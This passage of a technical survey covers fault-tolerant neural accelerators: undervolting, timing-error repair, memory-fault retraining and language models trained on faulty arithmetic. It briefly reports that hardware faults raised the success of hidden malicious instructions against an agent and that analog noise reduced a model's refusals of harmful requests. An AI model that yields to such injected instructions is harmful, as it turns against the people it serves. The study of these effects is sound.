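All the units must stay in step, so the whole array would pause in about half of its cycles. Ignoring the errors is no better. At 85% of the normal voltage, only 0.01% of operations in a digit classifier were late, but the late bits were the high-order ones, so the typical error in one layer's outputs was 34 times the average activation.

ThUnderVolt takes the time for the repair from the next unit in the column. Suppose that four units hold the products 8, 5, −3 and 6, so the running sum should go 8, 13, 10, 16. If the second unit is late, its correct sum of 13 is ready half a cycle after the tick. The third unit then skips its own product of −3 and passes 13 down, and the column finishes at 19 instead of 16. In general, the output is

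y = Σ wₖaₖeₖ₋₁

where eₖ₋₁ is 0 if the previous unit was late and 1 otherwise. The array never pauses, and each late result costs one product, which is usually small because most weights are small. The effect resembles dropout, a common training method that removes random connections. Timing errors in more than 10% of operations did not ruin accuracy.

Error rates also differ between layers. At 65% of the normal voltage, the worst layer of a network had between 2 and 20 times the error rate of the best. The program therefore divides a total error budget among the layers and sets a separate voltage for each. It starts with the layers that make the fewest errors, so that any part of the budget they cannot use goes to the others.

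Zhang and colleagues simulated the array in a 45-nanometre process and chose the lowest-energy setting that reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They compared it with the same array running at normal voltage and the same clock speed.

| Network | Accuracy at normal voltage | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 56% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 91.3% | 56% |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 73.9% | 50% |
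| Photographs (AlexNet, top-5) | 76.3% | 36% |

Without repair, accuracy held only up to a saving of about 20%, roughly where timing errors began. The repair therefore added 16 to 36 percentage points to the saving available from the margin alone, without any retraining.

The AlexNet figure is the least certain because the researchers simulated only 32 of the 256 columns in detail and injected errors at matching rates in the rest. The savings also seem to apply only to the array. The highest saving from ThUnderVolt's own contribution, 57.75%, equals 1 − 0.65², the saving expected at 65% of the normal voltage if power varies with the square of voltage. The researchers estimate that the array uses about 80% of the chip's power, so the whole chip would save about 46%. Error detection needs special flip-flops at 14 of the 40 positions in each unit, which raises power by about 3%.

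### Retraining around weak memory cells

For *MATIC*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) built a small 65-nanometre accelerator chip with eight MAC units and 9 kilobytes of weight memory. The chip normally runs at 0.9 volts. The two halves of each memory cell are meant to match but never quite do, so every cell has a preferred state. At a low enough voltage, reading a cell that holds the other value flips it to the preferred state, where it stays. The errors are therefore the same on every reading, and a test can map them.

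The training program rounds each weight and then forces the faulty bits to the values that the chip would return. If Q is the rounding function, the weight in use is

m = B_or B_and Q(w)

The mask B_and turns bits to 0 where a cell tends toward 0, and B_or turns them to 1 where a cell tends toward 1. The program keeps the unrounded weights for its updates, as in error-injection training. The resulting network fits only one chip, as with retraining around broken MAC units.

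At 0.50 volts, 28% of the memory cells failed. The table gives the share of wrong answers measured on the chip.

| Task | 0.9 V | 0.50 V, ordinary network | 0.50 V, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9.4% | 70.7% | 13.0% |
| Face detection | 12.5% | 33.6% | 15.6% |

Retraining prevents most of the accuracy loss, but the remaining three to four percentage points are far more than the 1% ThUnderVolt allowed. The networks were deliberately small, with only 32 hidden neurons in the one for digits, which left them little spare capacity.

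The chip also monitors its own memory to set the voltage. A controller picks the eight weakest working cells in each block as canaries, lowers the voltage in steps until one of them fails, and then raises it one step. In a climate chamber, this kept the voltage just high enough as the temperature changed between −15 and 90 °C. An ordinary chip would need a permanent voltage margin to handle the same range.

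| Logic voltage | Memory voltage | Clock | Energy per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 V | 0.90 V | 250 MHz | 67.1 pJ |
| 0.90 V | 0.65 V | 250 MHz | 49.0 pJ |
| 0.55 V | 0.55 V | 17.8 MHz | 20.6 pJ |
| 0.55 V | 0.50 V | 17.8 MHz | 20.0 pJ |

Kim and colleagues report a 3.3-fold reduction in energy, from 67.1 to 20.6 picojoules, at 0.55 volts. The chip makes no memory errors at that voltage, because the first cells failed at 0.53 volts at room temperature. Accepting errors in 28% of the cells reduces the energy by only another 3%, to 20.0 picojoules. Nearly all of the saving comes from removing the voltage margin and running the clock 14 times slower. The canaries make it safe to remove the margin, so they contribute more to the saving than the retraining does. Error tolerance should save more energy in larger memories, which contain more unusually weak cells. Kim and colleagues cite a 45-nanometre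 memory whose first cells failed at 0.66 volts.

Stutz and colleagues later trained on random bit errors to get a similar saving without a fault map for each chip.

### Repairing memory errors without retraining

A chip that can detect which bits are unreliable can also limit the damage when it reads them. *Minerva* (Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues, 2016) uses Razor circuits in the weight memory to flag suspect bits, and replaces each flagged bit with the weight's sign bit. For example, if the cell worth 64 fails in a weight of 23 (00010111), the weight reads as 87, and replacing the bit with the sign bit, 0, restores 23. If the cell worth 16 fails instead, the weight becomes 7. The replacement either restores the weight or moves it towards zero, which does little harm in a network whose activations are mostly zero.

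With this masking, a digit classifier tolerated failures in 4.4% of memory cells, which affect about 30% of its 8-bit weights. Zeroing the whole weight instead worked only up to a fault rate 44 times lower. The masking increases the memory's power use by 12.8% and works for any pattern of faults. Reagen and colleagues consider an alternative, retraining the network around each chip's exact faults, impossible to scale up.

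Minerva combines three savings. The average over five tasks was:

- 1.5 times less power from using fewer bits than the 16-bit baseline
- 2.0 times less from skipping activations close to zero
- 2.7 times less from lowering the memory voltage by more than 200 millivolts

Together, the changes reduce power 8.1-fold. Reagen and colleagues set an unusually strict limit on lost accuracy. They trained the same digit network 50 times from different starting points, found that its error rate of 1.4% varied by 0.14 points, and allowed all the changes together to add no more error than that. These results come from simulations of a 40-nanometre chip, though a full layout of the digit version came close to the predicted power, at 18.5 milliwatts instead of 16.3.

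Part of the saving from lowering the voltage again comes from using up safety margin. In the simulations, memory power had already halved at 0.7 volts, where almost no cells failed. Reagen and colleagues warn that noise, temperature and ageing would make real failures much more frequent at that voltage, so a designer could not assume that this saving comes without faults.

The Zaragoza studies protect activations instead of weights. Flip-and-Patch uses a factory test to find weak memory cells. If a memory word has bad cells only in its upper half, the chip stores the number with its bits in reverse order, so the faults fall on the low-order bits. In an 8-bit example, a stuck cell turns −2.125 into −10.125, or into −2.375 if the chip reverses the bits first. Words with bad cells in both halves go to a small reliable memory. Without protection, faults in the upper half alone reduced the average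 accuracy of ten image classifiers to a third of its normal level at 0.54 volts. With Flip-and-Patch, the classifiers kept their original accuracy and ran less than 0.05% slower.

Shift-and-Safe lowers the activation memory's supply voltage below 0.60 volts, the lowest voltage without errors, to a level where almost a quarter of the activations are faulty. The two highest bits after the sign are zero in 99.9% of activations, so the chip can shift each number two places to the left before storing it and back after reading it, which divides the error from a bad cell by four. The chip also stores copies of the worst-affected activations in unused parts of the memory. The memory used 46.6% less energy than at its nominal voltage but only 10.5% less than at 0.60 volts. Lowering the supply to 0.60 volts would have saved about 40% with no special circuits.

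Shift-and-Safe handles about twenty times as many faulty words as Flip-and-Patch, which lets it use 5% less energy. It uses 11% less energy than running at 0.60 volts and 40% less than running at the nominal voltage, again at the original accuracy. Toca-Díaz and colleagues simulated the accelerator in both studies.

### Keeping sums out of the slow bits

A network can also learn to avoid the calculations that fail. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 32 × 32 output-stationary array in a 2-nanometre process. At the nominal 0.7 volts, the array runs at 2.1 gigahertz. At 0.5 volts, its calculated speed is 1.3 gigahertz, but this falls to 1.0 gigahertz once the designer allows for differences between transistors.

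Slowing the clock this far avoids errors and reduces the energy per operation by about a third, but the work takes longer. Designers often judge such trade-offs by the energy-delay product, which is the energy of a task multiplied by its duration. This was 45% worse at 0.5 volts than at 0.7.

When the clock runs too fast for the voltage, some bits of the 24-bit running sum do not settle in time. Almost all the errors fell in the top seven bits when the transistors were identical, but errors began as low as the 12th bit when the transistors differed by realistic amounts. Maras and colleagues therefore train the network with limits on its weights, so that the sums fit into the bits that settle in time. The hardware masks the unreliable top bits and stops clocking them, which saves more energy. Some layers lose too much accuracy under such tight limits, so the chip slows its clock for those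 layers to give more bits time to settle.

The combination used 39% less energy than the array at 0.7 volts and had a 23% lower energy-delay product, with an accuracy loss of at most 1%. These two energy averages imply that a task takes about a quarter longer than at 0.7 volts, whereas the cautious version at 0.5 volts takes more than twice as long. The adapted training and hardware mainly improve speed, since they raise the energy saving only from about 33% to 39%. The result covers convolutional networks and transformers, but it comes from simulating the finished layout, and 2-nanometre chips vary enough that measurements could differ.

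### Running the clock faster

Speed can also be the goal. *Training for 'Unstable' CNN Accelerator* reports measurements on an FPGA board, using 8-bit networks and ImageNet photographs. AlexNet ran safely at 210 megahertz with a top-5 accuracy of 78.95%. Compared with that result, accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower at 250 megahertz, which is 19% faster, and 4.3 points lower at 260 megahertz. Going from 250 to 260 megahertz therefore increased speed by 4% but reduced accuracy by a further 3.8 points.

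Retraining with the overclocked board in the loop recovered 3.4 points of accuracy for AlexNet at the highest clock speed, 1.8 for VGG-16 and 2.0 for VGG-19. The small network LeNet was unaffected at 260 megahertz, but at 270 its accuracy fell to 10%, with or without retraining. The retrained networks stayed accurate in tests of up to 40 hours, so the errors were regular enough to learn. Another board of the same type would have different slow paths, and the experiment does not show whether the retrained network would work as well on it.

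Differences in speed between units also limit the clock of an array that makes no errors, because the clock must be slow enough for the slowest unit. If delays vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 3%, the slowest of 256 units is typically about 8% slower than average, and the slowest of 65,536 about 13%. If the larger array could do without the slowest 1% of its units, the rest would be at most 7% slower than average, and the clock could run over 5% faster.

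Ma, Tan, Wei and Yan addressed this problem in a 2019 conference paper, and *Improving the Performance of CNN Accelerator Architecture under the Impact of Process Variations* (2023) goes further with three remedies. The first rearranges the blocks of a weight matrix so that small layers leave the slow units idle. The second moves weights off slow units and relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels to keep the results close. The third assigns the least important weights to the slow units, much as SalvageDNN does with broken ones. The paper reports significantly higher speed with negligible loss of accuracy, based on a model of how delays vary across a chip.

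### Bit width as a design choice

Using fewer bits saves energy without any errors. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. The smaller multiplier also has less area where defects can occur, and a 4-bit weight has half as many memory cells to test or protect as an 8-bit weight.

Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (2025), in *GAVINA*, argue that these savings are far larger than those from low voltage, and that low-voltage designs with fixed 8-bit arithmetic cannot compete with error-free chips that use fewer bits. Their accelerator combines low voltage with the use of fewer bits. It multiplies one pair of bits at a time, so an 8-bit product takes 64 steps and a 4-bit product takes 16. Because the importance of each step is known, the chip can compute the high-order steps at 0.55 volts and the low-order ones at 0.35 volts, where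 errors are frequent but small. Memory and control circuits always stay at a safe voltage.

On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, this raised energy efficiency by 20%, which means 17% less energy for the same work, with negligible loss of accuracy. Halving the bit width of both inputs removes three quarters of the steps, so the comparison supports Fornt and colleagues' argument. The 17% comes from simulating the layout of a 12-nanometre chip. The simulation used a statistical model of the errors because simulating one image in detail took two hours. The design did not include the circuit that switches the voltage, and losses in that circuit would reduce the saving.

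In Minerva, by contrast, lowering the voltage saved more power than shortening the numbers did. The result differs mostly because Minerva's designers shortened the weights only to 8 bits, and memory used most of the remaining power by the time they lowered the voltage.

Storing weights in fewer bits does not make a network safer from random bit errors. With 1% of bits flipped, only 3.9% of 4-bit weights are wrong, compared with 7.7% of 8-bit weights, but an average flip moves a 4-bit weight by nearly a quarter of its range and an 8-bit weight by about an eighth. The mean squared error is almost the same in both cases because three quarters of it comes from the top bit, and every weight has one top bit.

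Maras and colleagues found that timing errors corrupted results with nearly the same probability for 4-bit and 8-bit values, although they had expected fewer failures with 4-bit values. Both feed the same 24-bit running sum, where the slow paths are. To give the carries more time, a designer has to use fewer bits for the sum as well as for the inputs.

Rounding also lowers accuracy, which leaves less room for errors. In ThUnderVolt's tests, going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers lowered AlexNet's top-5 accuracy from 79.06% to 76.33%. This loss of 2.7 points is larger than the 1% loss that ThUnderVolt then allowed for timing errors, which it measured from the 8-bit accuracy.

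### Choosing bit width and protection together

If a chip protects only its most important circuits, the number format affects how much it must protect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, tune the number format and the protection together to defend against soft errors. They first measure which neurons, and which bits of each neuron, matter most. A small separate unit recomputes the important neurons, while the main array handles the rest. Within each unit, duplicate circuits protect only the logic that produces the important bits. This protection is finer-grained than the partial redundancy of Xu and colleagues, which repeats whole layers.

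Bit width matters here because the accelerator cuts a long sum down to 8 bits, and the choice of which bits to keep determines how much logic is involved in computing the important ones. The researchers restrict this choice when they convert the network to short numbers, which reduces the circuitry that needs a duplicate without losing accuracy.

These choices interact because marking more neurons as important requires a larger recomputing unit but may allow lighter protection in the main array. The program therefore uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the design with the least extra hardware that meets set limits on accuracy, reliability and speed. This method fits a statistical model to the designs tested so far and uses it to pick the next one to test. The combined designs did better overall than those that protected only the neurons, the array or the circuits.

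Another way to save energy is to use approximate multipliers, which leave out part of the logic, such as some of the carries, and return a product close to the right one. Siddique and Hoque (2023) found in *Exposing Reliability Degradation and Mitigation in Approximate DNNs under Permanent Faults* that this can make a network much more vulnerable to permanent faults. In one case, a stuck bit lowered accuracy by 56% with approximate multipliers and by 4% with exact ones, because the approximation had already used up much of the network's tolerance for errors.

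Retraining is especially slow for such chips because ordinary graphics processors must simulate every approximate multiplication. Siddique and Hoque cite an estimate of 89 days for a 50-layer network. Their method, Fal-reTune, avoids retraining by identifying which weights fall on faulty units and adjusting the weights with a mapping function made for the approximate multiplier. They report improvements of "up to 98%" with as many as half the units faulty. That figure is more plausible as the accuracy reached than as the gain, because guessing already gives 10% accuracy on tasks with ten classes.

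These results come from simulations with small image sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Siddique and Hoque also found no fixed relation between a multiplier's energy use and its fault tolerance. Designers therefore have to test each approximate multiplier for fault tolerance separately, but they may not have to give up energy savings to make a design more tolerant.

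## Training large language models to run on faulty arithmetic

Most research on fault tolerance uses image classifiers with fewer than 150 million weights. Large language models have billions, so retraining them takes far more computation, but more efficient arithmetic would also save far more energy.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then adds that token to its input and repeats, so one wrong token can alter the rest of the answer. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Both layers mainly compute matrix products.

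### One wrong bit in an ordinary model

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three conventionally trained models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks. They ran the models in 16-bit floating point and flipped one random bit per run in an activation or a weight. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.0 points on programming tasks.

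A single bit position can account for much of this loss. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest model was 84.0% accurate without faults. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation reduced this to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower average accuracy by 21.2/16, or 1.3 points, which matches the drop observed with random flips at the same stage of the calculation. Integers were the most robust of the number formats compared. The 16-bit format of Google's TPUs was the least robust because its longer exponent allows larger errors.

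The feed-forward layer's last step, which compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, was the most fragile. Huang and colleagues computed only this step with 8-bit integers. On a set of science questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. The change improves average accuracy only if more than about 39% of runs suffer a fault, which is far more than radiation would cause.

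The tests above changed only the numbers in the network. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a graphics processor's registers, which hold memory addresses as well as the network's numbers. Across six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, one flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If the flips acted independently, eight would disturb 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86%, of runs, so they hardly interacted. As the number of flips rose, crashes became the main failure. Most crashes came from illegal memory accesses, which retraining cannot prevent.

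Larger models were not consistently more fault-tolerant than smaller ones. Chai and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks, and the larger model tolerated faults better in only 7 of the 18 comparisons. They tested very few examples per task, so the individual comparisons are unreliable.

Language models also run inside agents, programs that repeatedly call a model to choose actions and then return the results to it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one random weight per run, because common memory protection corrects only single-bit errors. In a smart-home test, the accuracy of a 27-billion-weight model fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output length rose by 51%. Most of the extra output came from a few runs in which the model repeated one token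 until it reached the length limit. In another test, the same model completed the task in about a quarter of the runs in which it had issued a malformed command, because the agent reported the failure to the model, which could then try again.

Some faults did harm that an accuracy test would miss. Rubey and colleagues reproduced one faulty weight across a full set of security tests. Hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 43% of cases with the fault and 31% without it, although the faulty model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks.

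### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight could reduce a model's accuracy to guessing and raise its perplexity a thousandfold. They called the few weights that matter this much super weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that assigns equal probability to ten possible tokens, and none to the rest, has a perplexity of 10.

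*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so such tests can miss severe damage. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect. A large value alone therefore doesn't make a weight a super weight; it must also produce an extremely large activation that later layers depend on.

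In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 texts tested. A fault in a random one of its 1.28 billion weights would have about a 1 in 140 million chance of hitting one of these nine, so tests with single random flips almost never reveal the danger of losing one. But a chip that lost each weight 2% of the time would lose at least one of the nine in about 17% of its runs (1 − 0.98⁹).

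Retraining only the super weights doesn't work. When Subramanian and colleagues trained up to 8,192 of the largest weights and froze the rest, accuracy fell to about 25%, the same as guessing among four answers. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their feed-forward layers into parts called experts and use only some of them for each token. Huang and colleagues found that one such model was less sensitive to wrong weights, because many of the faults fell in experts it was not using. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small group of experts that these models' calculations depend on.

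### Turning wrong products into missing ones

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (October 2026), Trevor McCourt, Ila Fiete and Isaac Chuang of MIT train language models from scratch for unreliable chips. They assume a chip that runs its arithmetic at a very low voltage, detects the resulting errors and discards the affected products instead of correcting them. The model therefore has to learn to work without those products.

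The detection relies on remainders. Suppose that the chip adds four products:

12 × 5 + 3 × 8 + 10 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 178

A small separate circuit does the same calculation with each factor's remainder after division by 7:

5 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 52

Both 178 and 52 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so the chip accepts the result. If a timing error flips the bit worth 64, the sum becomes 242, which leaves a remainder of 4. The chip then discards all four products and continues from the sum it had before adding them. ThUnderVolt also drops products to keep the array running, but it drops a correct product to gain time to repair a late one.

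The check uses a 3-bit remainder circuit, which needs only about 3²/12², or 6%, of the adders in a 12-bit multiplier. Correcting the error in hardware could require more resources than the multiplication itself.

A check with the number 7 misses any error that is a multiple of 7. It catches any error that flips only one bit, since no power of two is a multiple of 7. But timing errors can corrupt several bits at once, and about one in seven errors of random size would go undetected. A second check with the number 5 would reduce this to one in 35. The training experiments assumed that the chip catches every error.

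They simulated the discarded products by setting each block of four numbers to zero with probability p. A sum of 512 products has 128 blocks, so at p = 0.02 it loses 2.6 blocks on average, or about 10 products. Only 7.5% of such sums (0.98¹²⁸) keep all their products. At p = 0.2, the highest rate tested, a sum loses about 102 products on average.

### Training with and without faults

McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of models in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, at 17 fault rates from 0 to 0.2. The training text came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the experiments took 40,000 GPU-hours. They trained the "fault-hardened" models with new random faults at every step and tested them at the same fault rate. They used only the loss with errors, whereas Stutz and colleagues averaged the losses with and without errors.

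For comparison, McCourt and colleagues tested conventionally trained models with 50 million weights under faults. At high enough fault rates, more training made these models worse. They suggest that the cause may be outliers called super weights, and cite *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) as evidence that such outliers become more common as training continues. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one model size.

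Faults made the conventional models less certain. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving both logits reduces this to 73% without changing their order. Doubling the logits would undo that, but the faults also scrambled them in ways that no rescaling could repair. The fault-hardened models lost almost no capacity until the fault rate in testing exceeded the rate in training.

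### How capacity changes with size

To compare fault-hardened models of different sizes, McCourt and colleagues define an effective capacity η. It is the number of weights a fault-free model needs to reach the same loss on the same amount of training data:

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the fault-hardened model, and D is the number of training tokens. If a model with 400 million weights does as well under faults as a fault-free one with 200 million, its relative capacity η/N is 0.5.

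The loss of language models usually follows a scaling law, a formula that predicts it from the model's size and the amount of training data. McCourt and colleagues added one term, containing α₂, to the standard law:

L = E + exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²) + exp(β₀ − β₁d)

Here n = ln(N/N₀) and d = ln(D/D₀), with N₀ and D₀ fixed at 40 million. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Every tenfold increase in size divides the second term by the same factor without α₂, but by an increasing factor if α₂ is positive.

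Setting the loss of a fault-hardened model equal to that of a fault-free one, with unlimited data and the same E, gives its relative capacity:

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0) and c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0). In the experiments, faults made α₁ smaller and α₂ larger. Relative capacity therefore fell at first as the models grew, reached a minimum and then recovered. At high fault rates, α₂ stopped rising while α₁ continued to fall, which McCourt and colleagues interpret as a sign that the errors were becoming too severe to correct.

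The next table shows the shape of the curve for invented values: c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.025.

| Weights | Relative capacity |
|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.74 |
| 300 million | 0.67 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 |
| 100 billion | 1.57 |

The last figure is implausible, because it would mean that a model losing products at random did as well as an intact model with 57% more weights. The recovery must slow down at some size. The full law has another term for this slowdown, but it was too small to measure in the experiments.

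McCourt and colleagues see the recovery as evidence that the models learn "good" error-correcting codes. A good code spreads information out and needs only a fixed share of extra storage as the amount of information grows. With the simplest protection, storing copies, each piece of information needs more copies as the total grows to keep the risk of any error constant, so the useful share of the storage shrinks towards zero. They conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, relative capacity stays above a fixed positive value however large the model becomes.

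The evidence for such codes is indirect because it comes from the curve, not from the models' internal workings. McCourt and colleagues have released the trained weights, so others can look for the codes in them.

### The cost in training data

Fault-hardened models also need more training data. If δ is the number of tokens a fault-free model would need for the same result, the ratio is

ln(D/δ) = (β₀(p) − β₀(0))/β₁(0) + (1 − β₁(p)/β₁(0)) d

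Faults reduced β₁, so this ratio grows with the amount of data. If β₁ falls by 5% and β₀ stays the same, a fault-hardened model trained on 4 billion tokens needs 1.26 times as much data as a fault-free one, and a model trained on 4 trillion tokens needs 1.78 times as much. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the extra training needed would keep growing even if relative capacity recovered. However, the extra training happens only once, while any energy saving recurs each time the model runs.

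### Does the recovery depend on the assumptions?

The simulated faults followed a pattern that was convenient for training, with blocks failing independently and staying missing for a whole text of up to 1,024 tokens. Real timing errors depend on the numbers being multiplied, so they would change from token to token and recur in the slowest circuits.

Some operations stayed free of faults, including normalisation, the activation functions, and the first and last layers. These account for less than 1% of the arithmetic in large models. But the last layer, which computes the logits, was the most sensitive part in Chai and colleagues' tests, so a real chip would need reliable circuits for it.

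These protected layers may partly explain why relative capacity falls at first. The model with 50 million weights has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and layers 512 numbers wide, so its first and last layers together contain 2 × 8,192 × 512 weights, or 17% of the total. In the largest model, they contain only 2% to 3%. Faults can therefore reach a larger share of the weights as the models grow. That share keeps rising, so it cannot explain why relative capacity later recovers.

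The fits also rely on a fixed value for E, the loss that remains however large the model is. McCourt and colleagues set E to 1.55 at every fault rate because their models were too small to measure it. If faults raised E by even 0.05, a fault-free model of limited size could match a fault-hardened one of any size, and relative capacity would fall towards zero as models grew. Such a difference would be hard to detect, because the part of the loss that depends on size was still about 0.78 in the largest models. They report that setting E to 1.85 instead made no meaningful difference, but this changed E equally at all fault rates, so it could not show whether E differs between them.

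They also set α₂ to zero for the fault-free models and fitted it freely for the others. If the fault-free loss curves as well, the calculated capacities are wrong. They answered doubts about the formula by arguing that the trend also appears in the raw data. They subtracted the effect of limited training data from each measured loss, then found the fault-free model size that gives the same loss. The recovery remained, so it does not depend on the added term. But this check still uses the fitted data term and the fault-free law without curvature, so it does not rule out errors from curvature in the fault-free loss. Fitting α₂ for the fault-free models too would be a simple test.

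The training settings are another possible source of curvature. McCourt and colleagues found that more careful tuning slightly improved the large models but caused deviations from the usual scaling laws, so they kept simpler settings. Their main result is also a deviation that matters most in large models, so someone should repeat the experiment with settings tuned separately for each model size and fault rate.

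These objections make it risky to extrapolate the measured trend from 1 billion weights to 100 billion, though they don't refute the trend itself. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a test at 100 billion weights would take about 10²⁶ operations, or 100 million GPU-hours, 2,500 times as many as their study used. They suggest first testing small models on simple data, where the loss can get close to E.

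The study did not measure energy either. If a model keeps 70% of its capacity, it has to be about 1.4 times as large to match a fault-free one, so the chip must use at least 30% less energy per operation to break even. McCourt and colleagues say future hardware could save "orders of magnitude". To cut switching energy tenfold by lowering voltage alone, a chip would have to go from 0.7 to 0.22 volts, where circuits are extremely slow.

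### Adapting finished models to analog noise

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapt existing language models, rather than training new ones, to run on analog hardware that multiplies inside its memory, such as resistive memory. This hardware stores weights imprecisely, so nearly every weight is slightly wrong, whereas the faults in McCourt and colleagues' work remove a few products completely.

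The original training data is often unavailable, so the original model first generates 20 billion tokens of text. A copy of the model then learns to reproduce the original's predictions on this text, a method called distillation, while the program imitates the analog chip. It rounds the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits and adds random noise to the weights:

W′ = W + γ · max|W| · τ

The program takes the maximum separately for each output channel and draws τ from a normal distribution, and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. It also clips the largest weights after each training step.

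Clipping the weights improved robustness more than the noise did, as it had for Stutz and colleagues' image classifiers, and using both worked best. The size of the noise depends largely on the biggest weight in a channel. If that weight is 1.0 and a typical one is 0.05, noise of 2% of the maximum is 40% of the typical weight. Clipping the maximum to 0.2 reduces this to 8%.

Büchel and colleagues tested two models with noise based on measurements of a 64-core chip, but did not run the models on the chip. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K, one of the nine tests in the average, is a set of school mathematics problems.

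| Model and test | Original, no noise | Original, noise | Adapted, no noise | Adapted, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9 | 58.5 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8 | 22.6 | 36.3 | 30.8 |

Adaptation recovered about half of the average loss, even though the adapted models were also subject to 8-bit rounding. Results also varied less between noise patterns. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 8.1 points to 1.0. But the smaller Llama model lost 9.5 points on GSM8K before any noise was added, so average accuracy understates the loss on difficult tasks.

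Noise also reduced how often the original Phi-3-mini refused harmful requests, from 82% to 73%. The adapted version refused about 81% with or without noise.

Training on 96 V100 graphics processors took about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini (about 22,000 GPU-hours) and 90 hours for the Llama model (about 8,600 GPU-hours). At an illustrative price of $0.50 per GPU-hour, adapting Phi-3-mini would cost about $11,000. Every chip with similar noise can use the same adapted model, which weakens Xie and colleagues' objection to the cost of retraining. Retraining Phi-3-mini separately for 1,000 chips would take about 22 million GPU-hours if each run took as long.

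McCourt and colleagues did not try adapting already trained models to missing products. If that worked, large models could be tested with far less computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so adapting a model with 100 billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take about 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of their estimate. A model that size might need more tokens, and the test would not establish a scaling law, but it could show whether a large model can tolerate these faults at all.

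Low-rank adaptation further reduces the computing resources needed for retraining. It leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to the original. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used this method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Under analog noise, the model's accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 points below that of the digital version. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, also allow for errors in the training calculations, so that the analog hardware could do the training itself.

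## How retraining compares with redundancy, error checking and spare hardware

Retraining adapts the network to a faulty chip, while the alternatives leave the network unchanged and either restore the correct sums or detect errors in them. Ait Alama and colleagues write that when a unit in a systolic array fails permanently, engineers usually isolate it, repeat its work on a spare unit, or take the whole accelerator out of service.

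### Removing columns and adding spare units

Removing every column that contains a faulty unit wastes a smaller share of a small array than of a large one. With 1% of units faulty, a 32 × 32 array keeps about 72% of its columns (23 of 32), while the 256 × 256 array described earlier keeps about 8%. The slowdown also depends on the layer. In the output-stationary array that Liu, Chu and colleagues simulated, each column computes one output channel, so a layer with 64 output channels takes two passes on 32 columns but three on 23.

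Spare units can keep some of those columns in use. One low-overhead arrangement gives each row a spare that can replace any unit in the row. At a fault rate of 1%, a 32 × 32 array has about ten faulty units and 32 spares. But one spare cannot repair a row with two or more faulty units, and at this rate 74% of chips have at least one such row. Liu, Chu and colleagues found that sharing spares by column or diagonally did little to solve the problem, and that clustered faults made it worse. The switches that connect the spares also took up more area than the spares.

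### Recomputing the work of faulty units

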